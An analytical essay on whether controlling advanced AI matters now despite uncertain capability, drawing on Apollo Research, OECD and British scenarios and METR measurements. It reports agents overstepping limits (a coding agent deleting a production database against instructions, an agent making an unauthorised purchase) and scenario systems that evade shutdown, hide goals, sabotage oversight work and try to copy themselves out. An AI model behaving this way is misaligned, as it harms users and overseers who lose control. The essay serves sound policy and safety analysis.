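# Is controlling advanced AI a present concern when its future capability is deeply uncertain?

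## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks such as writing, programming, translating and planning. Expectations range from progress levelling off soon to machines outperforming people at nearly everything, and nobody has a method for settling which is right. Since the mid-twentieth century, some mathematicians and computer scientists have warned that people could lose control of capable machines. Others have replied that the danger, if it exists, is too far off to work on. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the research organisation Apollo Research, point out that California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models now both place duties on developers concerning loss of control.

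### Models and agents

Companies first train a large language model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numerical settings to improve its predictions. They then train it on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic checks score the model's attempts and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. To run the model as an agent, engineers use a program that gives it a task, carries out the step it writes (such as a web search, a command or a purchase), returns the result so it can write the next step, and continues until the task ends.

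Nobody writes the behaviour of such a system line by line, so developers learn what it does largely by testing it. The score used in training is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and a model can earn a high score in ways they never intended. The harm an agent can do depends on its surroundings as well as on the model. Stix and colleagues distinguish an agent's affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities for action that its environment offers, from its permissions, meaning what its operators authorise it to do with them. Giving a model a company's database password, for example, changes the problem of controlling it, even though the model is the same.

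### Control and its loss

Control is people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. Some engineers also use "AI control" more narrowly, for one family of safeguards. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot promptly correct or stop it. It can be brief and local, or permanent and global. If an agent drafts a foolish email and its user deletes it, the agent has made an error, but no one has lost control.

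Stix and colleagues describe two small-scale commercial cases. In one, a coding agent wiped an entire production database although its user had told it to change nothing. In the other, OpenAI's agent Operator was asked only to find the cheapest option but bought the item, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before irreversible actions. Both agents had finished acting before the user could step in.

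Sources disagree on whether such cases count as loss of control. The EU code describes it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, covers the lost database case. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, uses the term only for systems outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The lost database case falls far short of that definition.

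Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what scholars mean by the phrase. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. They rated those 12 on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and divided the range into three degrees.

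| Degree | Events it covers | Where the boundary lies | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Losses below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | Between that figure and an existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

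The lower boundary comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. The larger figure allows for inflation. In a typical bounded case, a system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, so recovery is slow but eventually succeeds.

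The three degrees are useful, though the method behind them is rough. Stix and colleagues used a single economic estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show the two varying separately and has no place for a mild nuisance that can never be eradicated. They also don't count deviations as loss of control, because no concrete scenario in the literature fell below the $1.4 billion line. That reflects what scenario writers choose to write about, and few write about one firm losing a database. The wider definition given above includes small cases because they are the ones people can observe. Stix and colleagues accept that some contained incidents may be early warnings of larger ones, and they wrote before the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents took unauthorised actions on real systems.

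### Four questions

Arguments about whether to act now tend to run four questions together:

1. Does control fail in today's systems?
2. Could a catastrophic failure happen later?
3. Would work done now make such a failure less likely?
4. Is the reduction worth what the work costs?

The work in question is safety work: research, testing, security and institution-building meant to keep AI systems under control and to limit the harm when control fails. A little algebra shows how the questions fit together. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody does the work, and *q* the probability if somebody does. Let *H* be the harm and *C* the cost of the work, including any benefits of AI that it delays. Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and by that measure work aimed at the catastrophe pays for itself when

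(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

If a catastrophe is impossible, *p* is zero and the case for the work fails. The case also fails if a catastrophe is possible but the work makes no difference, because *q* then equals *p*, however large the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 1 per cent and the work removes a tenth of it. The reduction is one in a thousand, so the work is worthwhile if the harm exceeds a thousand times the cost. The argument from a tail risk, an outcome of low probability and very large harm, therefore depends on favourable answers about possibility, effectiveness and cost together. It does not strictly require any failure in today's systems.

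Present failures enter the sum in another place. If the work also prevents harm from systems already in use, call that benefit *B*, and the condition becomes

*B* + (*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

If AI stopped improving tomorrow, the second term might shrink to almost nothing, but *B* could still exceed *C*. Even a firm that thinks talk of catastrophe is absurd has good reason to pay for permissions that stop an agent from deleting its records. However, the two terms may come from different work, so showing that some safety work is justified today does not show that all of it is. Tighter access rules for office agents could yield a large *B* but do little about a system able to outwit its operators, while theoretical research on systems that do not yet exist could be worth nothing if AI stopped improving.

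Most public argument concerns *p*, but a forecast of *p* does not settle the other terms in the sum. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for the research institute RAND, in a text drafted mainly by language models under the researchers' direction. It notes that a decision-maker who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance learns little about whether a given action would change that chance. It adds that two people who accept the same forecast, such as a government official and a venture capitalist, can still decide differently because they weigh security against innovation differently or have different options.

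### The span of futures, and deep uncertainty

Four scenarios cover the range of possible futures for AI. In a plateau, the most capable systems stop improving much, though their use may keep spreading. With modest productivity gains, AI adds a little to output each year, as other useful business technologies do. Transformative AI changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Superhuman AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Governments and institutes have developed more detailed sets of similar scenarios.

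These futures overlap. Capability could plateau and still be followed by years of modest gains as firms catch up, and superhuman AI could exist in a laboratory for some time before it transformed anything outside. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat capability, deployment and social transformation as separate stages. They mostly discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and they show how much forecasts depend on such wording. In a 2023 survey they cite, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task.

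A die is the standard example of measurable uncertainty. A fair one shows a six one time in six, which anyone can check by throwing it a thousand times, so a bet that pays £12 on a six is worth £2 a throw. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight called this kind of uncertainty "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the kind that nobody can measure. He noted that ordinary speech uses "risk" loosely for both. It still does, and "tail risk", for example, is seldom risk in Knight's sense.

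Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes or the right model of what produces them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes. Advanced AI meets all of these conditions. Researchers cannot estimate probabilities from past transitions to superhuman AI, because there have been none. They also do not agree on which capabilities would let a system cause a serious loss of control, or at what level. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and danger.

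The inequality above shows the practical effect. Suppose the harm would be 10,000 times the cost of the work. An adviser who believes the work cuts the chance of catastrophe by one in a hundred will value it at a hundred times its cost. An adviser who believes the cut is one in a hundred thousand will value it at a tenth of its cost. Both calculations are sound, but they give no way to decide which adviser to believe, so decision theorists have looked for rules that don't require agreed probabilities. Deep uncertainty does not always prevent a decision, though. If the harm were a million times the cost, both advisers would approve the work.

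### The dispute since 1951

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, raised the question of controlling intelligent machines on a BBC radio discussion programme. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He was making a forecast about machines that nobody had built, and he said little about how people would lose control of them.

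In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used existing checkers programs to explain how a machine can escape its maker's control. The programs could re-weight their own strategy from the record of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat the person who had programmed them. In Wiener's view, their makers had already lost completely effective control of them.

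Wiener saw danger in speed and in badly stated purposes. A machine may act so fast that its operators understand what it is doing only after it has finished, too late to switch it off. His example of a bad purpose was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. If a machine is too fast to interrupt, Wiener wrote, people had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

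Neither danger requires a machine smarter than people. Wiener expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time, and thought the dangers would arise anyway. His argument therefore applies to today's systems and would still hold if AI capabilities stopped improving. He also anticipated a problem in reinforcement learning, where the score a system is trained to maximize can differ from what its designers intended.

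The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Fortune (2016) reported the shorter, now familiar version he gave at a conference the next year: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

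In the long version, Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but objected that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". His objection was about whether present work would help, though the short version sounds like a denial that the danger is real. He thought job losses were the more pressing worry, but told the 2016 audience that he did not object to other people studying the danger. His technical evidence came from the AI of the time. Splinter quotes him as saying that translation programs had read far more English and Chinese than any person could and still translated much worse than people, so human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

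Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in October 2019 with *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that when to start depends on how long a solution takes to prepare as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. He also thought the Mars comparison was false, since no one is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments already spend heavily on making AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* had made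 a similar point against the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had cited a survey in which most experts put superintelligence more than 25 years away, and inferred that they saw no threat.

Russell is right that distance in time is a weak reason for inaction, but his asteroid example assumes a known object, a known date and well-understood physics. The economist Robin Hanson (2020), in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review of the book from which Russell drew his article, thought the warning about AI had none of these. To him it was closer to being told that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with us at some future time, or to hearing in the year 1500 that nuclear weapons were possible. He argued that people in such a position usually do best to gather general resources and wait, and that engineers have almost always waited for fairly concrete designs before working out how to prevent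 particular failures. Russell wanted the whole field to stop building machines that optimise a fixed objective, and Hanson thought this was a huge change to demand for the sake of systems whose outline nobody knew.

Hanson's objection weakens as designs become concrete. By late 2025, Stix and colleagues could point to agents on the market with known permissions and failures, and engineers can work on those failures with ordinary methods. The objection still applies to superhuman AI to the extent that such systems would differ from today's models.

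## Scenarios drawn up by governments and institutes

Hanson complained that nobody could describe the systems Russell wanted people to prepare for. Several public bodies have since tried to describe them by writing scenarios, which are detailed accounts of different ways AI could develop by a given date. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published four in February 2026, and the British government published five in June. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, had published five in July 2025, including one in which AI progress plateaus.

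### How a scenario exercise works

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the British Government Office for Science, shows the method most clearly. The Office, which advises ministers on science and long-term trends, wrote a first version in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They began by choosing five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that strongly affect the outcome and that nobody can predict with confidence: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each one, they drew an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

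Five axes with two possible outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked whether each pair of outcomes could occur together and discarded the combinations containing a pair that could not, a technique called morphological analysis. A single impossible pair rules out 2³ = 8 combinations, because the other three axes can still vary. Thirteen combinations remained. The experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a narrative for each.

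For the 2026 edition, the Office kept this framework but rewrote the evidence and the narratives. It separated labour displacement from adoption, because a technology can spread widely without replacing many workers, which brought the number of uncertainties to six. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 for each uncertainty. Officials from across government took part in workshops, and the outside advisers and reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the Oxford computer scientist Mike Wooldridge.

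In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) built their scenarios mainly around how fast capability would grow. They reviewed the research literature, interviewed nine specialists in computing and robotics, including Russell and the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and revised their drafts after comments from a wider OECD expert group. They supplemented this work with extrapolated trends to make the scenarios more concrete.

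### Why the authors give no probabilities

Neither team says how likely its scenarios are. The Government Office for Science leaves likelihoods out of scope, arguing that more data and calculation cannot resolve uncertainty as they can resolve risk. This is Knight's distinction again, and the Office overstates it. The Office also advises officials to work out what they would need to measure to tell which future they were moving towards, and this advice would be pointless if data could not narrow the range.

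The scenarios do not suit probabilities that add up to 100 per cent, because they do not exclude one another. The Office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or to pass from one into another. The narratives are also very detailed. One includes a stock-market correction in 2028, and every such detail makes the whole story less likely to come true as written. The probability of any narrative coming true in full is close to zero, but that is little help in judging whether something broadly like it will happen.

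The simpler explanation from Hobbs and colleagues is that their experts disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions. The interviews still produced a rough ranking. When asked what they expected by 2030, the experts described levels of performance that matched the two middle scenarios, but they accepted that a much wider range was plausible.

Neither exercise gives probabilities for its scenarios. "Plausible" can describe an outcome with one chance in a hundred or one with even odds, and a reader who sees four scenarios side by side may assume that each has a one-in-four chance. Anyone estimating *p*, the chance of catastrophe without safety work, has to turn to surveys and forecasts.

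### Four speeds of progress

The OECD paper uses evidence available up to October 2025 and divides possible futures into four classes. For software work, it expresses each class as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Class | AI systems in 2030 | What people still do | Software time horizon | Historical parallel |
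|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much like those of 2025 | Write detailed prompts, supply context, review results | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for well-defined tasks | Define the tasks, review important decisions | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Able to do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Set broad directions and limits | 24 days | Computer chips under Moore's law |
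| Progress accelerates | As good as people, or better, at most or all cognitive tasks | Collaborate where necessary | Over a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues used simple rules to calculate the horizons, starting from 137 minutes, the longest horizon in their data for software tasks, and a doubling time of seven months. In the first class, the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing. In the second, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before, which allows between four and five doublings by mid-2030. A constant doubling time allows about eight. In the fourth class, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

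The days in the table are 24 hours long, so 24 days means 576 hours of skilled work, or more than fourteen 40-hour weeks. Under the acceleration rule, if the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, an unlimited number of doublings fits into 70 months, because 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70. No real system will do that, and Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating at one month, where they think the measure stops being useful. They call the 10 per cent figure relatively arbitrary. The fourth scenario would arrive in 2027 if the figure were 30 per cent, and in 2034 if it were 3 per cent.

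They found reasons for and against every class and ruled none of them out. Developers may run short of electricity or data, investors may lose patience, and bigger models may bring smaller gains than before, as some developers have already found. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They also cite an estimate that developers could train a model in 2030 with 10,000 times as much computing power as OpenAI used for GPT-4. The evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development is mixed too. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, developers with coding assistants completed 26 per cent more tasks, but another trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20 per cent.

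Because the evidence is so divided, planners keep a scenario on the list unless something rules it out, so the range tends to be wide. This is sensible for planners who want to avoid surprises, but it means that a scenario's inclusion gives little reason to think it likely.

Hobbs and colleagues describe what AI systems will be able to do and how much supervision they will need, but not how control might fail. In their account, as systems improve, people stop reviewing individual results and set only broad limits, which gives them fewer chances to catch a mistake before it takes effect. The experts pointed out that the amount of human involvement is partly a design choice, so developers could keep more of it than the technology requires.

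In "Simple AI Agents", a variant of the stalled future, general progress largely stops, but developers get better at training existing models to check their own work, and agents become reliable enough to handle simple computer tasks alone. Unsupervised activity could therefore increase even if capability plateaus.

### What happens to control in the British scenarios

The Government Office for Science covers failures of control under the heading "security". A security score of 1 means that AI systems often act in unintended ways and evade human control, and that malfunctions and malicious use are severe and widespread. A score of 5 means that systems do what their operators intend and stay under control, though some malicious use continues. The table uses the scores from the full narratives, which differ slightly in places from the descriptions of the accompanying charts.

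| Scenario | Capability | Security | What happens to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Agents still act unexpectedly, for example by deleting emails or documents, and attackers can hijack them. The fallout is limited. Cuts in investment hold back safety research. |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Operators occasionally lose control. Rogue systems have gathered resources, evaded shutdown and coordinated huge numbers of copies. |
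| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Systems generally act as intended and developers can partly verify their reasoning. Nobody can be sure that every country follows the agreed standards. |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Systems generally act as intended, but people overrule them less and less. |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | The leading system has acquired goals of resisting control and hides them. It runs critical systems and secretly sabotages work that might limit it. |

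Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score and almost the same description of what AI can do, but their security scores are two points apart. In the narratives, the gap comes mainly from who has the systems and how much freedom the systems have. In Open Frontier, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with private ones. Users can remove the safeguards with a little further training, their use of the models is hard to monitor, and firms often give the systems considerable access and autonomy. In Slow Burn, firms restrict what agents may do because they worry about liability, reliability and public opinion. Stix and colleagues would call these differences in affordances and permissions.

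Systems in Augmented Growth are more capable than in either of the previous two scenarios, and better controlled. In this scenario, dangerous incidents in the late 2020s frighten developers into serious technical work and push allied governments to adopt shared safety standards. In Transformation Economy the technical work also succeeds, but control weakens because agents carry out whole projects and the people who formally approve the big decisions seldom change them. No system does anything its operators have forbidden, so this is not loss of control, but people have less practical ability to direct what happens.

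In Take-Off, the leading system picks up unwanted goals during training without its developers noticing. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but such incidents look isolated and the fixes appear to work. Its owners are in an arms race and dismiss the warnings. Looking ahead to 2040, Take-Off says that such a system could at worst pose an existential threat.

In its findings, the Office lists AI systems operating outside human control among the things that could do significant harm even without dramatic gains in capability, so it does not treat control as a problem of superhuman AI alone.

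### How far the scenarios support that view

The authors chose the scores rather than measuring them. The original team selected its scenarios partly for their diversity, so the method should produce varied scores. The Government Office for Science expects that higher capability will generally bring lower security, because safety measures lag behind. In 2026 it added Augmented Growth, which runs against that tendency, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The scenario coherently describes how better AI could come with better control, but gives no evidence that this will happen.

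The security score also combines control with malicious use. Slow Burn scores 4 partly because cyber defences generally keep pace with attackers, while Open Frontier scores 2 largely because of hostile states and criminals. The gap between the scores therefore overstates how much the scenarios differ on control. The written descriptions are better evidence of what the authors think, and rogue systems appear in only one of them.

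A more serious limit is that even the lowest capability score, 1, assumes progress beyond the level of 2026. The Office says that systems with that score would be substantially more capable than those available when it wrote. In Open Frontier, they outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity and can automate cyber campaigns lasting weeks. The scenario supports the claim that control could fail well short of superhuman AI, but it cannot show that control would remain a serious problem if progress stopped now. The OECD's stalled scenario covers such a halt but leaves out control failures, so the case for safety work in that future has to rest on experiments and incidents involving existing systems.

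The Office also left out any response by the British government, so that officials could test their own policies against each scenario. This limits what anyone can conclude about whether safety work is worthwhile. The scenarios describe harm without British intervention but don't estimate how much that intervention would reduce it, which is the difference between *p* and *q*. They do include other governments' policies, and the good outcome in Augmented Growth depends on those policies.

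Officials can narrow the range of scenarios again when they use them. The Department of Health and Social Care, whose work the Government Office for Science presents as a model, assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That may be reasonable for a department planning how to deploy advanced AI. But it also dropped Open Frontier, the only scenario in which operators lose control of systems that are not especially advanced by 2030 standards, so it did not test its plans against that possibility.

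Agreement between the British and OECD scenarios is weaker support than it might appear, because they share contributors. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is among the outside experts thanked in the British one. One of the nine specialists the OECD team interviewed worked at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that helped produce the British scenarios. The OECD team also held discussions with the International AI Safety Report's writing team. The OECD says on its page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* that the paper contributed to the safety assessment in that report's 2026 edition. The range from a stall to acceleration by 2030 therefore reached the international report partly through people who were already talking to one another.

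### Whether events have overtaken the lowest scenarios

On one measure, the OECD's lowest scenario was out of date almost at once. It puts the time horizon for software, the length of task that AI systems can finish alone, at 4 hours in 2030. The Government Office for Science cites a figure of about 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared, from the research organisation METR. METR changed its test tasks between an earlier reading of 137 minutes and this one, so some of the difference may come from the test. Even so, 12 hours is ahead of the path on which progress merely continues, because at one doubling every seven months the horizon would take about 17 months to grow from 137 minutes to 12 hours.

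This rules out a stall that began in 2025, at least for software tasks, but progress could still stop later and at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues allow for this, giving the example of rapid advance until 2027 followed by a halt. A software test also does not show how well systems handle the unreliable, open-ended work that they still struggle with in 2030 under the stalled scenario. The Office warns that METR's figure describes one kind of task at partial reliability and does not imply the same autonomy on other tasks.

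The two slow British scenarios are harder for events to overtake, because progress in both slows only after 2028. But AI systems may reach the software ability they describe early. In these scenarios, AI systems can complete software tasks by 2030 that would take an experienced person days. Current systems can already complete twelve-hour tasks, equal to a day and a half of ordinary work, though only half the time. The other limits in the scenarios, such as weak original insight, poor retention of new skills and a need for intermittent human help, could last much longer. If software ability advances first, the failures imagined in Open Frontier could happen before 2030, because its rogue systems depend far more on skill with computers than on strategic judgement or original science.

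Slow Burn's account of control also depends on unexpected behaviour having limited consequences. That has become harder to take for granted since the 2026 incidents, in which agents reached other organisations' systems. Those incidents cannot disprove a scenario set in 2030, and in Augmented Growth dangerous incidents lead to better control. But the 2026 incidents happened while capability was still below the lowest score on the Office's own scale.

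## Measured trends in capability and economic effect

Several organisations now measure how quickly AI is improving and how much it adds to the economy. AI's test scores have risen quickly, while its economic effects have grown slowly. The rising scores are evidence against an early plateau in capability, but only weak evidence about future economic output.

### Time horizons

The most widely cited capability series comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced its main measure, the time horizon. METR gives people and AI agents the same self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks the results. Most of the human times come from contractors with about five years' relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier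 AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from people's successful attempts.

For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, the curve has the form

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. It also doesn't mean even odds on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon on METR's original tests, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the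 rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-measured 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The first five rows of the table come from those measurements. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March, so its current values differ somewhat.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
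| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The measured rate of growth depends on the starting date and the choice of tasks. The horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Over a year, those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. When METR changed its test set, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, so the measured growth between the same two models became steeper.

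METR's measurements are least reliable for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, using estimates for the rest. The newest models also succeed at nearly all the tasks, which leaves few failures for estimating the task length at which their success rate drops to half. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

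METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the first results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

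These measurements show that progress on checkable software tasks has not stalled, but they are weaker evidence that superhuman AI is coming. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and those tasks are also the easiest to include in tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential trends. However, the time horizons differed widely between activities, and the data were often poorer.

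### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single test eventually becomes too easy, sometimes within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored less than 1 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working memory.

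The research institute Epoch AI tries to avoid this problem by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

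In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to about one doubling of METR's 80 per cent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months, both close to METR's latest figure. This agreement is only modest corroboration, because both measures use many of the same models and similar kinds of test.

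Epoch AI's index is better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between them. A five-point gain near the top may not represent as large an advance as a five-point gain lower down, because that depends on how Epoch built the scale. Any claim that progress has doubled in speed depends on this too. Epoch found acceleration on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. It warned that progress may not have accelerated similarly on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

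### AI's contribution to AI research

Progress could accelerate through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over part of the work of improving AI and each generation of models speeds up the development of the next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of attempts to monitor training runs, but only 25 per cent of attempts to write the code that runs finished models. According to iXBT, OpenAI's specialists attributed most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people.

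These figures are hard to reconcile with a horizon of a working week, since the agents still fail at more than half of real tasks lasting two to four hours. Naam bases his argument on this gap. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, he calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR times contractors who start with no knowledge of the project, while a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times faster. Naam attributes much of the rest to real work being messier than a test.

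He also finds that the gap widened between June and October. That comparison is less reliable because, as OpenAI warns, its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

The best evidence of a speed-up in AI research and development comes from Anthropic. The company had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that it was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic's pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

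Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative methods and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR also cautions that earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

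METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration, but other inputs may have. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse.

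Even a real doubling could be a one-time increase to a faster but steady rate. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in the models must speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of further improvements slows it down. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in the conclusion. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

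### Productivity and adoption

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, makes the classic case for a modest economic effect. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on each. About 20 per cent of tasks were exposed to AI, and he assumed that firms could profitably automate about 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14.4 per cent, productivity would rise by roughly 0.66 per cent over the decade (0.046 × 0.144).

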